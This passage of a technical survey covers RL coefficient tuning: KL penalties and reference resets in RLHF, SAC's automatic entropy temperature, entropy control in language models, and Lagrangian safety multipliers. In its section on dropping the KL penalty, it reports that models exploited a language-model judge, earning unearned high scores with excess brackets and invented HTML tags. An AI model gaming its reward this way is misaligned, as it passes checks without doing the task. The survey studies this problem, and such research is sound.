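Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that β mattered mostly through the drift it produced. If that were exactly true, developers could ignore β's history and look only at the final KL divergence. They studied over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the score of an imperfect "proxy" reward model while true quality stalls or falls. They used a second "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality.

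In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), Gao et al. varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the initial model, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. Because the penalty also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, they set it to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also noted that PPO restrains each update, which slows the drift from the initial model but doesn't cap it. This indirect effect seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

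More recent evidence suggests that the route does matter. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared fixed penalties with reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy so that drift is measured from zero again. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and again used a gold reward model as the judge.

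Resets might help simply because they weaken the penalty. In the ideal case, each round at a fixed β reweights the current reference model's outputs by exp(reward/β). After i rounds the total factor is exp(i × reward/β), the same as for a single round at β/i. Six rounds at β = 0.3 therefore have the same ideal endpoint as one long run at β = 0.05 with the original reference model.

In theory, a fixed β, a falling β and resets of the reference model can all lead to the same policy, but Ackermann and colleagues found that their results differed in practice. No fixed β, however weak, matched the resets. For a model with one billion parameters, a falling schedule that kept the original reference model and used β/i in round i was notably better than a fixed β but still worse than resets. So both the schedule and the choice of reference model changed the result, at least on this task.

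The proposed explanation is that each round ends in a region where the reward model is accurate. As the reward levelled off within a round, the gradients shrank and the reward model's errors on the policy's current outputs fell. A reset then ties the policy to that region, whereas a falling β only loosens its tie to the original model.

Resets had a large advantage in three of the four models tested. For the one-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that beat a human-written reference rose from 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty to 78.1% with resets. For the fourth model the two methods were nearly level, at 82.5% and 82.0%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets were within a point of the ordinary penalty for two models and 3.6 points worse for the third. Resets also need many more gradient steps. The results are good evidence that final drift doesn't determine quality,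 but weaker evidence that resets are better in general.

Resets also change what a logged KL value means. After five resets, a value of 2 nats is the distance from the latest reference model, and the distance from the original model could be much larger. If a developer combined resets with the controller of Ziegler and colleagues, each reset would drop the measured drift to zero, and β would begin to fall again.

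### The move to small fixed coefficients

Most developers no longer adapt β. Lambert describes a return to "a small static β" or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL term at all. TRL, Hugging Face's widely used library for training language models with reinforcement learning, had an adaptive KL controller in version 0.11.4, but its maintainers removed the controller when they rewrote the library. Open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, has a fixed β of 0.05.

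The summarisation experiments in *REBEL* (2024) use a fixed coefficient of 0.05 for all five training methods they compare, including PPO. Ackermann and colleagues tested six fixed values between 0.03 and 0.08 for a summarisation model with one billion parameters, and four between 0.04 and 0.10 for one with 2.8 billion.

Lambert does not say why the controller was deleted. One plausible reason is that it was originally meant to make research runs comparable, which matters less to a developer who wants one good model. A fixed β is also a single setting, whereas the controller needs a target, a gain and a starting value. With a fixed β, however, the final drift can vary between runs, which is the problem Ziegler and colleagues set out to solve.

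### Recipes without a KL penalty

Many developers have removed the KL penalty entirely. This change followed the spread of rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. These checks are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less reason to keep the policy near its starting point, and the penalty slows learning.

Ackermann and colleagues tested how much this depends on the type of reward. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, fixed rules checked the answers, and in the other, a small language model with access to the correct solution judged them. The figures are the share of test problems that the models answered correctly.

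| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With fixed rules, dropping the penalty helped the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. With a judge, dropping it left the larger model far below its starting accuracy. The researchers saw unpenalised models get undeserved high scores from the judge by using excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. They did not tune β for these experiments, so a smaller coefficient might have hurt the 0.5-billion-parameter model less. Their own method, which penalises large gradients instead of drift, did better in all four cases than either keeping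 or dropping the penalty.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight model, states that its developers removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert describes this as removing the penalty outright, but the statement applies only to the stage that trains reasoning. In that stage, the developers used judge models or evaluation systems, depending on the subject, to mark each answer right or wrong. They don't specify an objective or mention a KL penalty for a later stage, which trains general behaviour partly with learned reward models.

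The β in the formula for the reasoning stage, set to 2, limits the mismatch between two programs, though a reader could easily mistake it for a KL coefficient. One program generates responses quickly and the other computes the gradients, and they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If one probability is more than twice the other, training ignores that token.

Sources disagree on whether Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a KL penalty. According to Lambert, the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the models whose developers kept a KL penalty. Both could be right if they are counting different penalties. A penalty on the distance from the policy that generated the latest batch restrains each update, as in PPO, and needs no frozen reference model.

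TMax, a recipe for training models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, provides a more direct comparison. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists a KL coefficient of 0.0. Lambert, a co-author, reports that they measured the trade-off and found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

Ivison and colleagues write that their runs often collapsed after 300 steps. They improved stability by other means: more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, more attempts per task in each batch, and more reliable infrastructure for running the tasks. Infrastructure alone could determine whether a run collapsed at 300 steps or trained smoothly to 1,000. With the final recipe, a nine-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of such tasks, rose from 20.5% to 29.6%.

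TMax still restrains the policy, but relative to the model that generated the training data. Its algorithm ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between generation and training. Lambert argues that this gap has become the main danger for models that use tools, because they take many turns per task and training often continues while older versions of the policy are still finishing their responses. In TMax, instability increased beyond ten turns and was absent below five. These recipes have therefore kept a limit on individual updates after dropping the penalty on total distance.

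Dropping the reference model also makes training failures harder to detect. Lambert notes that practitioners watch the KL curve during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A developer who trains without a penalty can still plot that curve, but only by running the reference model alongside the policy.

Removing the penalty doesn't always work, even where a program can check the answers. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training models to reason about space in videos easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and that a β as small as 0.0001 prevented the collapse. A coefficient that small would hardly restrain the ideal policy, so the benefit must have come from steadier training. The researchers suggest that the benefit may be specific to this kind of problem.

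### Where adaptive coefficients remain

Feedback on drift survives in some specialised work. *PowerGenie* (2026), which uses a generative model to design power converters, penalises drift from a frozen model and updates β by

β becomes β × exp(gain × (KL − target))

within a fixed minimum and maximum. Unlike the controller of Ziegler and colleagues, this rule responds to the gap in nats and doesn't clip it, so a drift far above the target can raise β sharply in one update. The bounds on β then provide the protection against extreme values that clipping provides in the older rule.

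*FG-ExPO* (2026) adapts β without a target for drift. Its coefficient depends on the policy's average accuracy on the current batch of problems, so the penalty weakens on hard batches, to encourage exploration, and strengthens on easy ones. Two runs with the same settings can therefore have different coefficient trajectories if one learns faster. Because the rule doesn't measure drift, it doesn't correct a policy that has moved unusually far from the reference model.

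## Automatic entropy coefficients

An entropy bonus keeps a policy random, much as a KL penalty keeps it close to a reference model. When a policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, its entropy is the logarithm of the number of actions minus its KL divergence from a policy that picks each action equally often. The entropy temperature α is therefore a KL coefficient whose reference model is completely random, and like β it is hard to choose in advance.

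### The objective of soft actor-critic

SAC trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. Both learn from a store of past experience. SAC looks for the policy that maximises the sum, over all steps, of

reward + α × entropy of the policy at that step

The critic's estimates include future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. If an action's estimated value is Q, the best policy chooses that action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). This is the reward-tilted formula again, with equal reference probabilities for all actions. Suppose two actions have values of 5 and 4. The policy picks the better one 73% of the time at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 0.2, and 55% at α = 5.

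The first version of SAC used a fixed α, which had to be tuned for every task. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) explains that this is because the size of the rewards differs between tasks and changes during training as the policy improves. In the example, if the difference in value grows from 1 to 5 while α stays at 1, the better action's share rises from 73% to 99.3%.

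### The temperature as a multiplier

Haarnoja and colleagues replaced the fixed α with a constraint that the policy's average entropy be at least some target, and maximised return subject to it. Because entropy is averaged over situations, the policy can be nearly certain where one action is clearly best and more random where several actions are about equally good. They set no upper limit on entropy. A policy that maximises reward alone would normally be deterministic, so they expected training to push entropy down to the target.

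Their derivation starts from the last step of an episode, where the Lagrangian is

reward + α × (entropy − target)

and α can't go below zero. For any given α, the term α × target is a constant, so the best policy is the one that SAC would find with that temperature. The best α is then the one that minimises α × (entropy − target). With the last step solved, the same argument applies to the step before it, and so on back to the start. Strictly, this gives a different α for every step. The practical algorithm uses one α throughout and updates it by

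α becomes α − step size × (entropy − target)

This is the update for the safety multiplier λ with the sign reversed, because the constraint sets a minimum instead of a maximum.

Haarnoja and colleagues alternate single gradient steps on the policy and α, instead of fully optimising the policy before each change in α. Convergence proofs for this shortcut assume convexity, which neural networks lack, but the researchers found that it worked in practice. They compared it on simulated control tasks with a version whose α was tuned separately for each task, and the automatic version performed well on all of them. They also used SAC to train a four-legged robot to walk in about two hours of real-world practice.

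In the simulated tests, the researchers used the policy's mean action instead of sampling, so the entropy target affected the final controller only through what the policy learned during training. A language model usually samples its responses in use, so the entropy at the end of training also affects its behaviour directly.

### The default target

The default entropy target in SAC is minus the number of action dimensions, so HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six motor controls, gets a target of −6. Entropy can be negative here because the actions are continuous, which means it is calculated from probability densities, and these can exceed 1. A control that varies uniformly between −1 and 1 has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while one that varies uniformly over an interval of width 0.37 has an entropy of about −1.

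The targets are easier to interpret as the spread of a normal distribution. The figures below assume that the distribution lies well inside the range from −1 to 1.

| Entropy per dimension (nats) | Standard deviation of the action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 |
| −1 (SAC's default) | 0.089 |
| −1.5 | 0.054 |
| −2 | 0.033 |

So the default target corresponds to random variation of roughly 0.09 in each control, on a scale from −1 to 1. Haarnoja and colleagues list the default in a table of hyperparameters without deriving it. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (You, 2023) calls it an empirical value. Its effect also depends on the units of the action. If a program expressed the same controls on a scale from −10 to 10, the entropy of the same behaviour would be 2.3 nats higher per dimension, and a target of −1 would require a policy ten times more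 precise.

With automatic tuning, researchers choose a target entropy instead of a temperature. This helps because one rule for setting the target worked on tasks that would otherwise each have needed their own temperature. But the rule is a heuristic, and later experiments found tasks where a different target works better.

### Different targets for different tasks

In *Soft Decomposed Policy-Critic*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) developed SDAC, a variant of SAC that divides each action dimension into 20 discrete choices. They state its entropy target per dimension, so SAC's default corresponds to −1. They tried targets from −2 to 1 on three simulated walking or hopping robots.

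Targets from −2 to 0 gave reasonable results, but a target of 1 made training fail in all three environments. Within the workable range, the one-legged Hopper did better with a higher target, while the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant did better with a lower one.

A target of 1 probably fails because no policy can reach it. As You notes, the entropy of a bounded action can't exceed the logarithm of the size of its range, which is 0.69 nats for a control between −1 and 1. α therefore keeps rising until it hits a ceiling, which Zhang and colleagues set at ln α = 2, or α ≈ 7.4. At that temperature, reward may have little influence on which actions the policy favours. This explanation assumes that SDAC measures entropy on the continuous scale, as its designers intended. Their printed formula inverts the necessary scale factor, but their worked numbers use the correct one.

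The best target also seems to depend on the algorithm. SDCQ, a second method in the same paper, did best with a target of 0 in all four environments tested. Zhang and colleagues also report the default targets inconsistently, giving SDAC's as −1 in the main text and −1.5 in an appendix, and SDCQ's as 0 in the main text and −1.5 in a table. Anyone reproducing these results would have to guess which values the reported runs used.

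### Targets below the lowest reachable entropy

An entropy target can also be too high. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) studied SAC on Atari games, where the policy picks from a short list of joystick moves. An earlier version of SAC for such problems set the target at 98% of the maximum entropy. In MsPacman, which has nine moves, that target is 2.15 nats. A policy that meets it can choose its most likely move only about 21% of the time, compared with 11% for a completely random player. Xu and colleagues report that this target performs poorly in most environments, because no good policy is that random.

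They then tried a target of 1% of the maximum, or 0.022 nats. The policy's entropy fell to about 0.1 and stopped there, while α kept falling exponentially. They think this is because some moves in MsPacman have almost the same effect, so preferring one doesn't increase the reward. A policy that is deterministic in 86% of situations, and picks between two equivalent moves at random in the other 14%, has an average entropy of about 0.1. Lowering α can't remove this randomness, just as no value of β changes the odds between two responses with equal rewards.

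The gap between entropy and target therefore keeps the same sign, so every update lowers α. Many programs update ln α instead of α, which makes the decline roughly exponential. With the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.0003, the settings Haarnoja and colleagues used for SAC, α could shrink to a tenth of its value in as few as 7,700 updates.

An entropy of 0.1 satisfies the constraint, which requires at least 0.022. The correct multiplier for a constraint with slack is zero, so the controller is following the Lagrangian when it drives α towards zero. But the method assumes that training will push entropy down to the target, and here it doesn't. Once α is close to zero, the entropy bonus disappears and SAC becomes ordinary reward maximisation. Xu and colleagues warn that the policy can then commit too early to the mistakes of a poorly trained critic, and that such a policy is hard to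 correct.

A temperature α that keeps collapsing is thus a useful warning that the policy can't reach its target entropy, provided that the logged entropy also stays above that target. A falling α alone is weaker evidence, because α also falls while a policy is still approaching a target it can reach. In BattleZone, another Atari game, the lowest reachable entropy is close to zero, and α didn't collapse with a target of 1% of the maximum entropy. In MsPacman, α declined only slowly when the target was half the maximum, which the policy could reach.

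Xu and colleagues propose lowering the entropy target during training. Their method, TES-SAC, starts the target at the maximum entropy and multiplies it by a constant below 1 whenever the measured entropy has settled near the current target. TES-SAC had the best result in 8 of 24 environments, more than any of the three constant targets they tested (98%, 50% and 1% of the maximum), but they ran each setting only three times.

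The timing of the reductions seems to matter. In MsPacman, a schedule that lowered the target at fixed intervals did much worse than TES-SAC, and α became extremely high early in training. TES-SAC still needs its own settings, including a threshold that decides when entropy has settled. Raising that threshold from 0.03 to 0.07 in MsPacman changed how fast the target fell but had little effect on the score.

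Some recent work also changes the target entropy during training. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, lower it steadily from −1 to −1.9 per dimension for continuous actions, which reduces the corresponding standard deviation from 0.089 to 0.036. For discrete actions, they lower it from 89% of the maximum entropy to about 9%. Reporting only that the temperature was "learned" would omit this schedule, which determines how random the policy should be at each stage.

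### Negative entropy and the critic

A policy that meets SAC's default entropy target has negative entropy, so the entropy "bonus" in the critic's estimates is a penalty. With six action dimensions and α = 0.2, the penalty averages 1.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted penalties over all future steps add up to about 120.

According to You's analysis, this comes from an error in the original derivation. The Lagrangian contains α × (entropy − target), which averages to zero when the policy is at its target, but SAC's critic uses only α × entropy. Leaving out the target, You argues, distorts the critic's values, so that a positive target causes too much exploration and a negative one too little.

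This objection seems right about the algebra but probably overstates the effect. If every episode has the same length, a constant penalty per step lowers the value of all actions equally, so it doesn't change which ones the policy prefers. The penalty can matter when some actions end the episode early, such as when a robot falls over, because a shorter episode incurs fewer penalties. You's experiment compares the two versions on a single pendulum task with one random seed. It uses a target of 0.5, so it doesn't test the negative targets that most SAC users have.

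Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCQ*, provide more evidence that negative entropy can cause problems. They study robots that start from recorded demonstrations and then improve by practice. Each action that SAC samples contributes −ln(density) to the entropy. When the policy is narrow, actions near its centre have densities above 1, so their contributions are negative and lower the apparent value of the actions the policy favours. Wu and colleagues argue that this shifts the policy, so the critic must evaluate unfamiliar actions, and its errors then shift the policy again.

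The paper shows such a failure on Relocate, a task for a simulated robot hand. With the default target of −1 per dimension, about 48% of the entropy contributions were negative after 30,000 steps. The critic's error diverged at around 38,000 steps, and the success rate then stayed at zero. SCQ, which replaces the usual entropy with an always-positive score, reached a success rate of about 76% after a million steps.

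That comparison changes both the entropy score and the target. The change of target may matter less than it seems, since SCQ's target corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1, close to the default's 0.089. Still, a second experiment better isolates the effect of the score's sign. On three other robot-hand tasks, Wu and colleagues kept the ordinary entropy score but replaced its negative contributions with zero. They also had to recalibrate the target, because a score that is never negative can't reach −1.

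Clipping the score to remove negative contributions raised the average area under the learning curve across the three tasks from 0.485 to 0.532, and the average number of successful training episodes from 3,072 to 3,899. SCQ's own score gave 0.581 and 4,299. The gain from clipping was moderate and uneven. On the door-opening task, the area rose only from 0.647 to 0.656, and on the pen task, two of the five runs with the clipped score never had a perfect evaluation.

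Training can be stable even when entropy is negative. Kleuker and colleagues trained critics on stretches of replayed experience, adding up the rewards and entropy terms over many steps. Earlier researchers had dropped most of these entropy terms because including them made SAC unstable. Kleuker and colleagues kept them all, with negative entropy targets for continuous actions, and training was stable across a wide range of hyperparameters. Agents trained with this critic had the highest peak score on five of seven continuous-control tasks.

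The amount of data may explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues focus on cases with few demonstrations and little practice. Both papers suggest that the critic can affect the outcome as much as the temperature rule does. Neither shows which target is best. Kleuker and colleagues did about 27,000 training runs and varied the learning rate of α by a factor of 60, but they used the same target schedule in every SAC variant.

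### Entropy collapse in language models

Entropy collapse occurs when a language model's policy entropy falls to near zero and the model gives almost the same response every time it receives a given prompt. This can halt learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are identical, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question.

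Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, analyses a simplified model that can set each token's probability separately. The gradient of the expected reward is never larger than twice the policy's entropy, so an entropy of 0.01 limits the gradient to 0.02. Shen's bound on how far the model can remain from the best reward grows as the probability of a best response shrinks, so a model that produces such a response once in a thousand attempts could have a small gradient and stop improving while it is still far from the best reward. Shen also cites Cui and colleagues, who observed that entropy falls quickly as accuracy rises, and that accuracy levels off once entropy has collapsed.

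Entropy bonuses have worked less well for language models than for robots and games. In Shen's experiments, adding an ordinary bonus to GRPO brought minimal gains. Cui and colleagues found that changing the size of the bonus did not affect validation accuracy on some mathematical tasks.

Shen attributes this to the number of possible tokens. The bonus pulls the policy towards giving every token the same probability. In MsPacman, that means a one in nine chance for each move, and several of the moves may be reasonable. A language model may have 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point. Shen's bound on the resulting loss of reward grows with the coefficient, the length of the response and the logarithm of the number of tokens. With a coefficient of 0.001, a response of 1,000 tokens and a single correct answer, the bound is about 11.5, more than ten times the reward of 1 that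 a correct answer might earn. The bound is a worst case and the actual loss may be smaller, but even a coefficient this small isn't guaranteed to be harmless.

A small synthetic test supports the explanation. Shen trained policies to choose among 100,000 actions and varied how many were optimal. An ordinary entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

### When a fixed coefficient fails

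A fixed coefficient can also stop working during a run. Shen reports a GRPO run with a constant entropy bonus. Entropy was stable at first, then fluctuated sharply after step 200 while performance levelled off. The training procedure could not adjust the coefficient in response.

The fluctuations probably have the same cause that Haarnoja and colleagues described for robots. A coefficient balances the entropy bonus against the reward gradient, and that gradient changes as the model improves. A single run can't establish that the fluctuations caused the plateau, since some other instability could have caused both. But it does show that a coefficient chosen based on the early part of a run may not control entropy later.

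### Four controllers

Shen's method, AEnt, adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy within a band. The coefficient rises in proportion to the shortfall when entropy is below the band, falls in proportion to the excess when entropy is above it, and otherwise stays the same. For example, with a band from 0.2 to 0.5 nats and a step size of 0.01, an entropy of 0.1 adds 0.001 to the coefficient, an entropy of 0.6 subtracts 0.001, and an entropy of 0.3 leaves it unchanged. The coefficient also has a minimum and a maximum, so a large swing in entropy can't push it to an extreme value.

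AEnt also measures entropy differently. At each position it keeps only the most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates the entropy from these rescaled probabilities. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.2 equally. The ordinary entropy is about 2.9 nats, of which the 10,000 unlikely tokens contribute 2.2. If AEnt keeps only the first two, the entropy is 0.66 nats. The bonus encourages the model to choose more evenly between plausible continuations, without making thousands of implausible ones more likely. In the synthetic test, this restricted bonus helped even when five or fewer actions were optimal.

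Three other controllers use different targets or rules. One applies the entropy bonus only while entropy is below a threshold. AER ties its target to the model's initial entropy and gives the bonus more weight on hard questions. EntroPIC uses proportional-integral control, which also solved the cos/sin problem of Ramirez and colleagues.

| Controller | Target | Response to a gap |
|---|---|---|
| AEnt | a band with a lower and an upper limit | changes the coefficient gradually outside the band |
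| Threshold switch | a minimum entropy | applies the bonus below the minimum and removes it above |
| AER | a level based on the initial entropy | adjusts the bonus, with more weight on hard questions |
| EntroPIC | a chosen entropy level | combines the current gap with the accumulated past gaps |

The threshold switch is closest to SAC's original constraint, since it enforces only a minimum. Above the threshold, the model trains on reward alone, so the bonus can't distort its choices. But the switch can't correct entropy that is too high. AEnt's coefficient falls when entropy is too high, and Shen reports that this helps prevent sudden growth in entropy and response length.

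A band also makes the controller less sensitive to noise, because small fluctuations inside it have no effect, but it makes the final entropy less exact. With a band from 0.2 to 0.5 nats, two runs could both be on target even if one ended with more than twice the entropy of the other. Researchers would need a single target level to compare training methods at equal entropy, as Ziegler and colleagues compared models at equal KL divergence.

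AER ties the target to the model's initial entropy, which accounts for differences between models at the start of training. If the target were half the initial value, a model that starts at 0.6 nats would get a target of 0.3, and one that starts at 0.2 would get 0.1. A fixed target of 0.3 would instead push the first model's entropy down and the second's up. Developers still have to choose the fraction, and a model that lost most of its entropy in earlier training would get a very low target.

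AER gives hard questions more weight, so its bonus also depends on what the model can already do. A single logged coefficient would therefore not show how strongly the bonus acted on any particular question. FG-ExPO similarly weakens its KL penalty on hard batches, so both methods allow more exploration where the model is failing.

A purely proportional rule cannot hold entropy at its target if doing so takes a steady correction. For example, if the required correction is 0.02 and the gain is 0.1, the rule produces that correction only while entropy is 0.2 nats away from the target. Proportional-integral control can close this gap because the integral part can supply the steady correction by itself, while the proportional part limits overshoot. Stooke and colleagues use the same combination for safety multipliers.

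None of these rules can correct an unsuitable target. If a model can't keep its entropy above AEnt's lower limit, the coefficient rises to its maximum and stays there. The bounds on the coefficient prevent the runaway values seen in MsPacman, but they also make the problem harder to notice, because a coefficient at its maximum looks steady on a graph.

### Accuracy and diversity

Shen tested AEnt on mathematical reasoning with several base models and datasets. One experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. AEnt consistently outperformed the baselines across several benchmarks.

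This is good evidence that the complete method improves accuracy on such problems, but weaker evidence that automatic adjustment itself helps. AEnt changes both the definition of entropy and the rule for setting the coefficient, and the synthetic test suggests that the new definition can help by itself. A comparison with plain GRPO can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require runs that all use AEnt's entropy measure and differ only in whether the coefficient is fixed or adaptive, with the fixed value tuned as carefully as the band.

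Accuracy also seems to depend on where the randomness is. Uncertainty between two promising steps in a proof can lead to a new solution, while a small chance of an irrelevant word at every step mostly produces errors. The evidence doesn't show that more entropy means better answers, since the ordinary bonus rewards entropy directly but achieved little.

A stable entropy curve does not prove that a model's answers are diverse. Automatic entropy controllers all act on a single average, and quite different behaviour can produce the same average. A model could word one solution in a hundred ways and have high entropy, while another could choose between two distinct proofs at the first step, then write either one almost word for word, and have very low entropy. To measure diversity, researchers would have to sample many answers to each question and count the different correct approaches.

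Accuracy on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, also doesn't show whether the same targets would suit training with a learned reward model. A more exploratory policy has more chances to find responses that such a model wrongly scores highly.

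## Safety multipliers in simulated control tasks

Researchers have tested the safety multiplier λ most thoroughly on simulated robots, where they can repeat a run many times and count every violation. Their results differ on which update rule works best, partly because some researchers count violations during training and others count violations by the finished policy.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

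A Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement-learning task. It lists the situations (states) and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward for each step, the starting states and a discount factor. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep each expected cost within its limit.

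PointGoal is a common test of this kind. A simulated robot on a flat surface can turn and drive forwards or backwards. It earns reward for reaching a goal and incurs a cost for touching hazards. The hazards often lie on the way to the goal, so the shortest route tends to have the highest cost.

The formal definition discounts later costs as well as later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by giving their controller the undiscounted total cost of each episode. The formal definition also applies the limit only to the policy that training produces, but they wanted it to hold throughout training because a real robot can damage itself while it is still learning.

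### Why the plain update overshoots

Under the plain rule, λ reflects the sum of past gaps between cost and limit. This causes trouble, as a small example shows. Suppose pursuing reward raises the average cost by 2 per update and the penalty lowers it by λ, so the cost is steady only when λ = 2. The limit is 25, the step size is 0.1, and training starts with a cost of 30 and λ already at 2.

Every update above the limit adds to λ. After five updates the cost has dropped to 24, but λ has peaked at 3.6 and keeps pushing the cost down, to 20 at the ninth update. By then λ is falling, and it drops to 0.4 at the fifteenth update, which lets the cost climb back to 30 by the nineteenth. The cycle then repeats, with λ about a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

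*Constrained Differential Optimization* (Platt and Barr, 1988) explains this behaviour by combining the equations for the model and the multiplier into a single equation, which has the same form as the equation for a mass on a spring with friction. The spring pulls the system towards the constraint, and the friction depends on how the objective and the constraint curve. The example above has no curvature, so it has no friction and never settles. When there is enough friction in every direction, the system settles at a solution that satisfies the constraint.

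Platt and Barr found that enforcing the constraint more strongly makes the oscillations faster and can slow convergence. To damp the oscillations, they added a penalty on the square of the violation. This penalty is zero when the constraint holds, so it leaves the solution unchanged. In a signal-decoding problem, the rule without a squared penalty oscillated and never settled, while adding one damped the oscillations at any strength from 0.02 to 2.0.

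The same problem occurs in deep reinforcement learning. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most of the environments they tried from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Another difficulty is that the right λ changes during training, because a robot may have more opportunities to incur costs as it gets better at earning reward.

### The PID update

Stooke and colleagues replaced the plain rule with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard method in engineering. After each batch of experience, it computes

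λ = max(0, K_P × gap + K_I × accumulated gap + K_D × rise in cost)

The gap is the current cost minus the limit, and the three K values, called gains, set the strength of each term.

The integral term, K_I × accumulated gap, is the plain rule. The accumulated gap can't go below zero, so a long period of low cost doesn't delay the response to a later violation. As in entropy control, this term is needed to hold the cost at its limit. Without it, and with K_P = 0.5, the cost in the example would settle at 29.

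The proportional term responds to the current gap and disappears when the gap closes. Suppose the example uses K_P = 0.5 and K_I = 0.1, with the integral term starting at 2. λ jumps to 5 at the first update, and the cost drops from 30 to 25.3 in two updates. The cost then dips to 23.9 and returns to 24.6 by the tenth update. The large swings are gone because λ falls as the cost approaches the limit, instead of rising until the cost crosses it.

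The derivative term responds to a rise in cost since the previous measurement, so it can raise λ before the cost exceeds the limit. Stooke and colleagues set the term to zero when the cost is falling, so it never slows a recovery. Because cost estimates are noisy, they also smoothed the proportional and derivative terms.

In their tests, proportional control damped the oscillations of a four-legged robot that had to press buttons, at cost limits from 50 to 200. On another task with the same robot, raising K_I under the plain rule also made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but return eventually fell. At K_I = 0.1 on the button task, λ swung so widely that the penalty alternated between having almost no weight in training and having almost all of it. With proportional control and K_I = 0.001, λ was steadier, and the robot could learn from the reward at every update.

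Stooke and colleagues compared rules by adding up all the violations during a training run. Proportional-integral control reduced this total in all four environments they tested, for values of K_I below 0.1. Each result was an average of four runs. In a separate test, adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the rise in cost towards the limit.

The right gains still depend on the scale of the reward, because λ, like β, matters only relative to that scale. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient. With this correction, multiplying or dividing the rewards by ten on PointGoal had almost no effect on the course of training, though the same changes had a large effect without it.

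### Disturbance rejection and corrections during violations

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another technique from engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats everything unpredictable about a system as a single disturbance, which it continuously estimates and compensates for. Here the disturbance includes noise in the cost estimates and the effects of changes in the policy.

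ADRC also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit. This prevents a large early gap between the cost and the limit from driving λ too high. Suppose the cost starts at 75 with no upward or downward trend, the limit is 25, and the target's speed setting is 0.1 per update. The target is then about 62 after 10 updates, 45 after 20 and 27 after 50.

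Zhang and colleagues measured the share of PPO training episodes whose cost exceeded a limit of 25, averaged over five seeds. Car and Racecar are wheeled robots.

| Task | Plain update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% |
| CarCircle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% |
| RacecarGoal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% |

ADRC did best on every task, while PID did worse than the plain update on two of them. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the disturbance estimate. When Zhang and colleagues substitute that estimate into their formula, they get a PID rule that follows the moving target, with gains that depend on one additional setting. If that setting is 1, the integral gain is 0.1 and the derivative gain is 1.01. The PID baseline used 0.01 for both, so some of the improvement could come from stronger gains. The moving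 target also matters. Without it, ADRC's violation rate in one RacecarGoal test rose from 33% to 65%, compared with 79% for PID.

Results with other learning algorithms were mixed. On RacecarButton, ADRC had more violations than the plain update with both DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that learn from stored experience. Fewer violations can also mean a more cautious policy. On the one-legged Hopper with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ADRC cut the violation rate from 39% under PID to 1%, but the average cost fell to 12, less than half the limit, and the return fell by a quarter.

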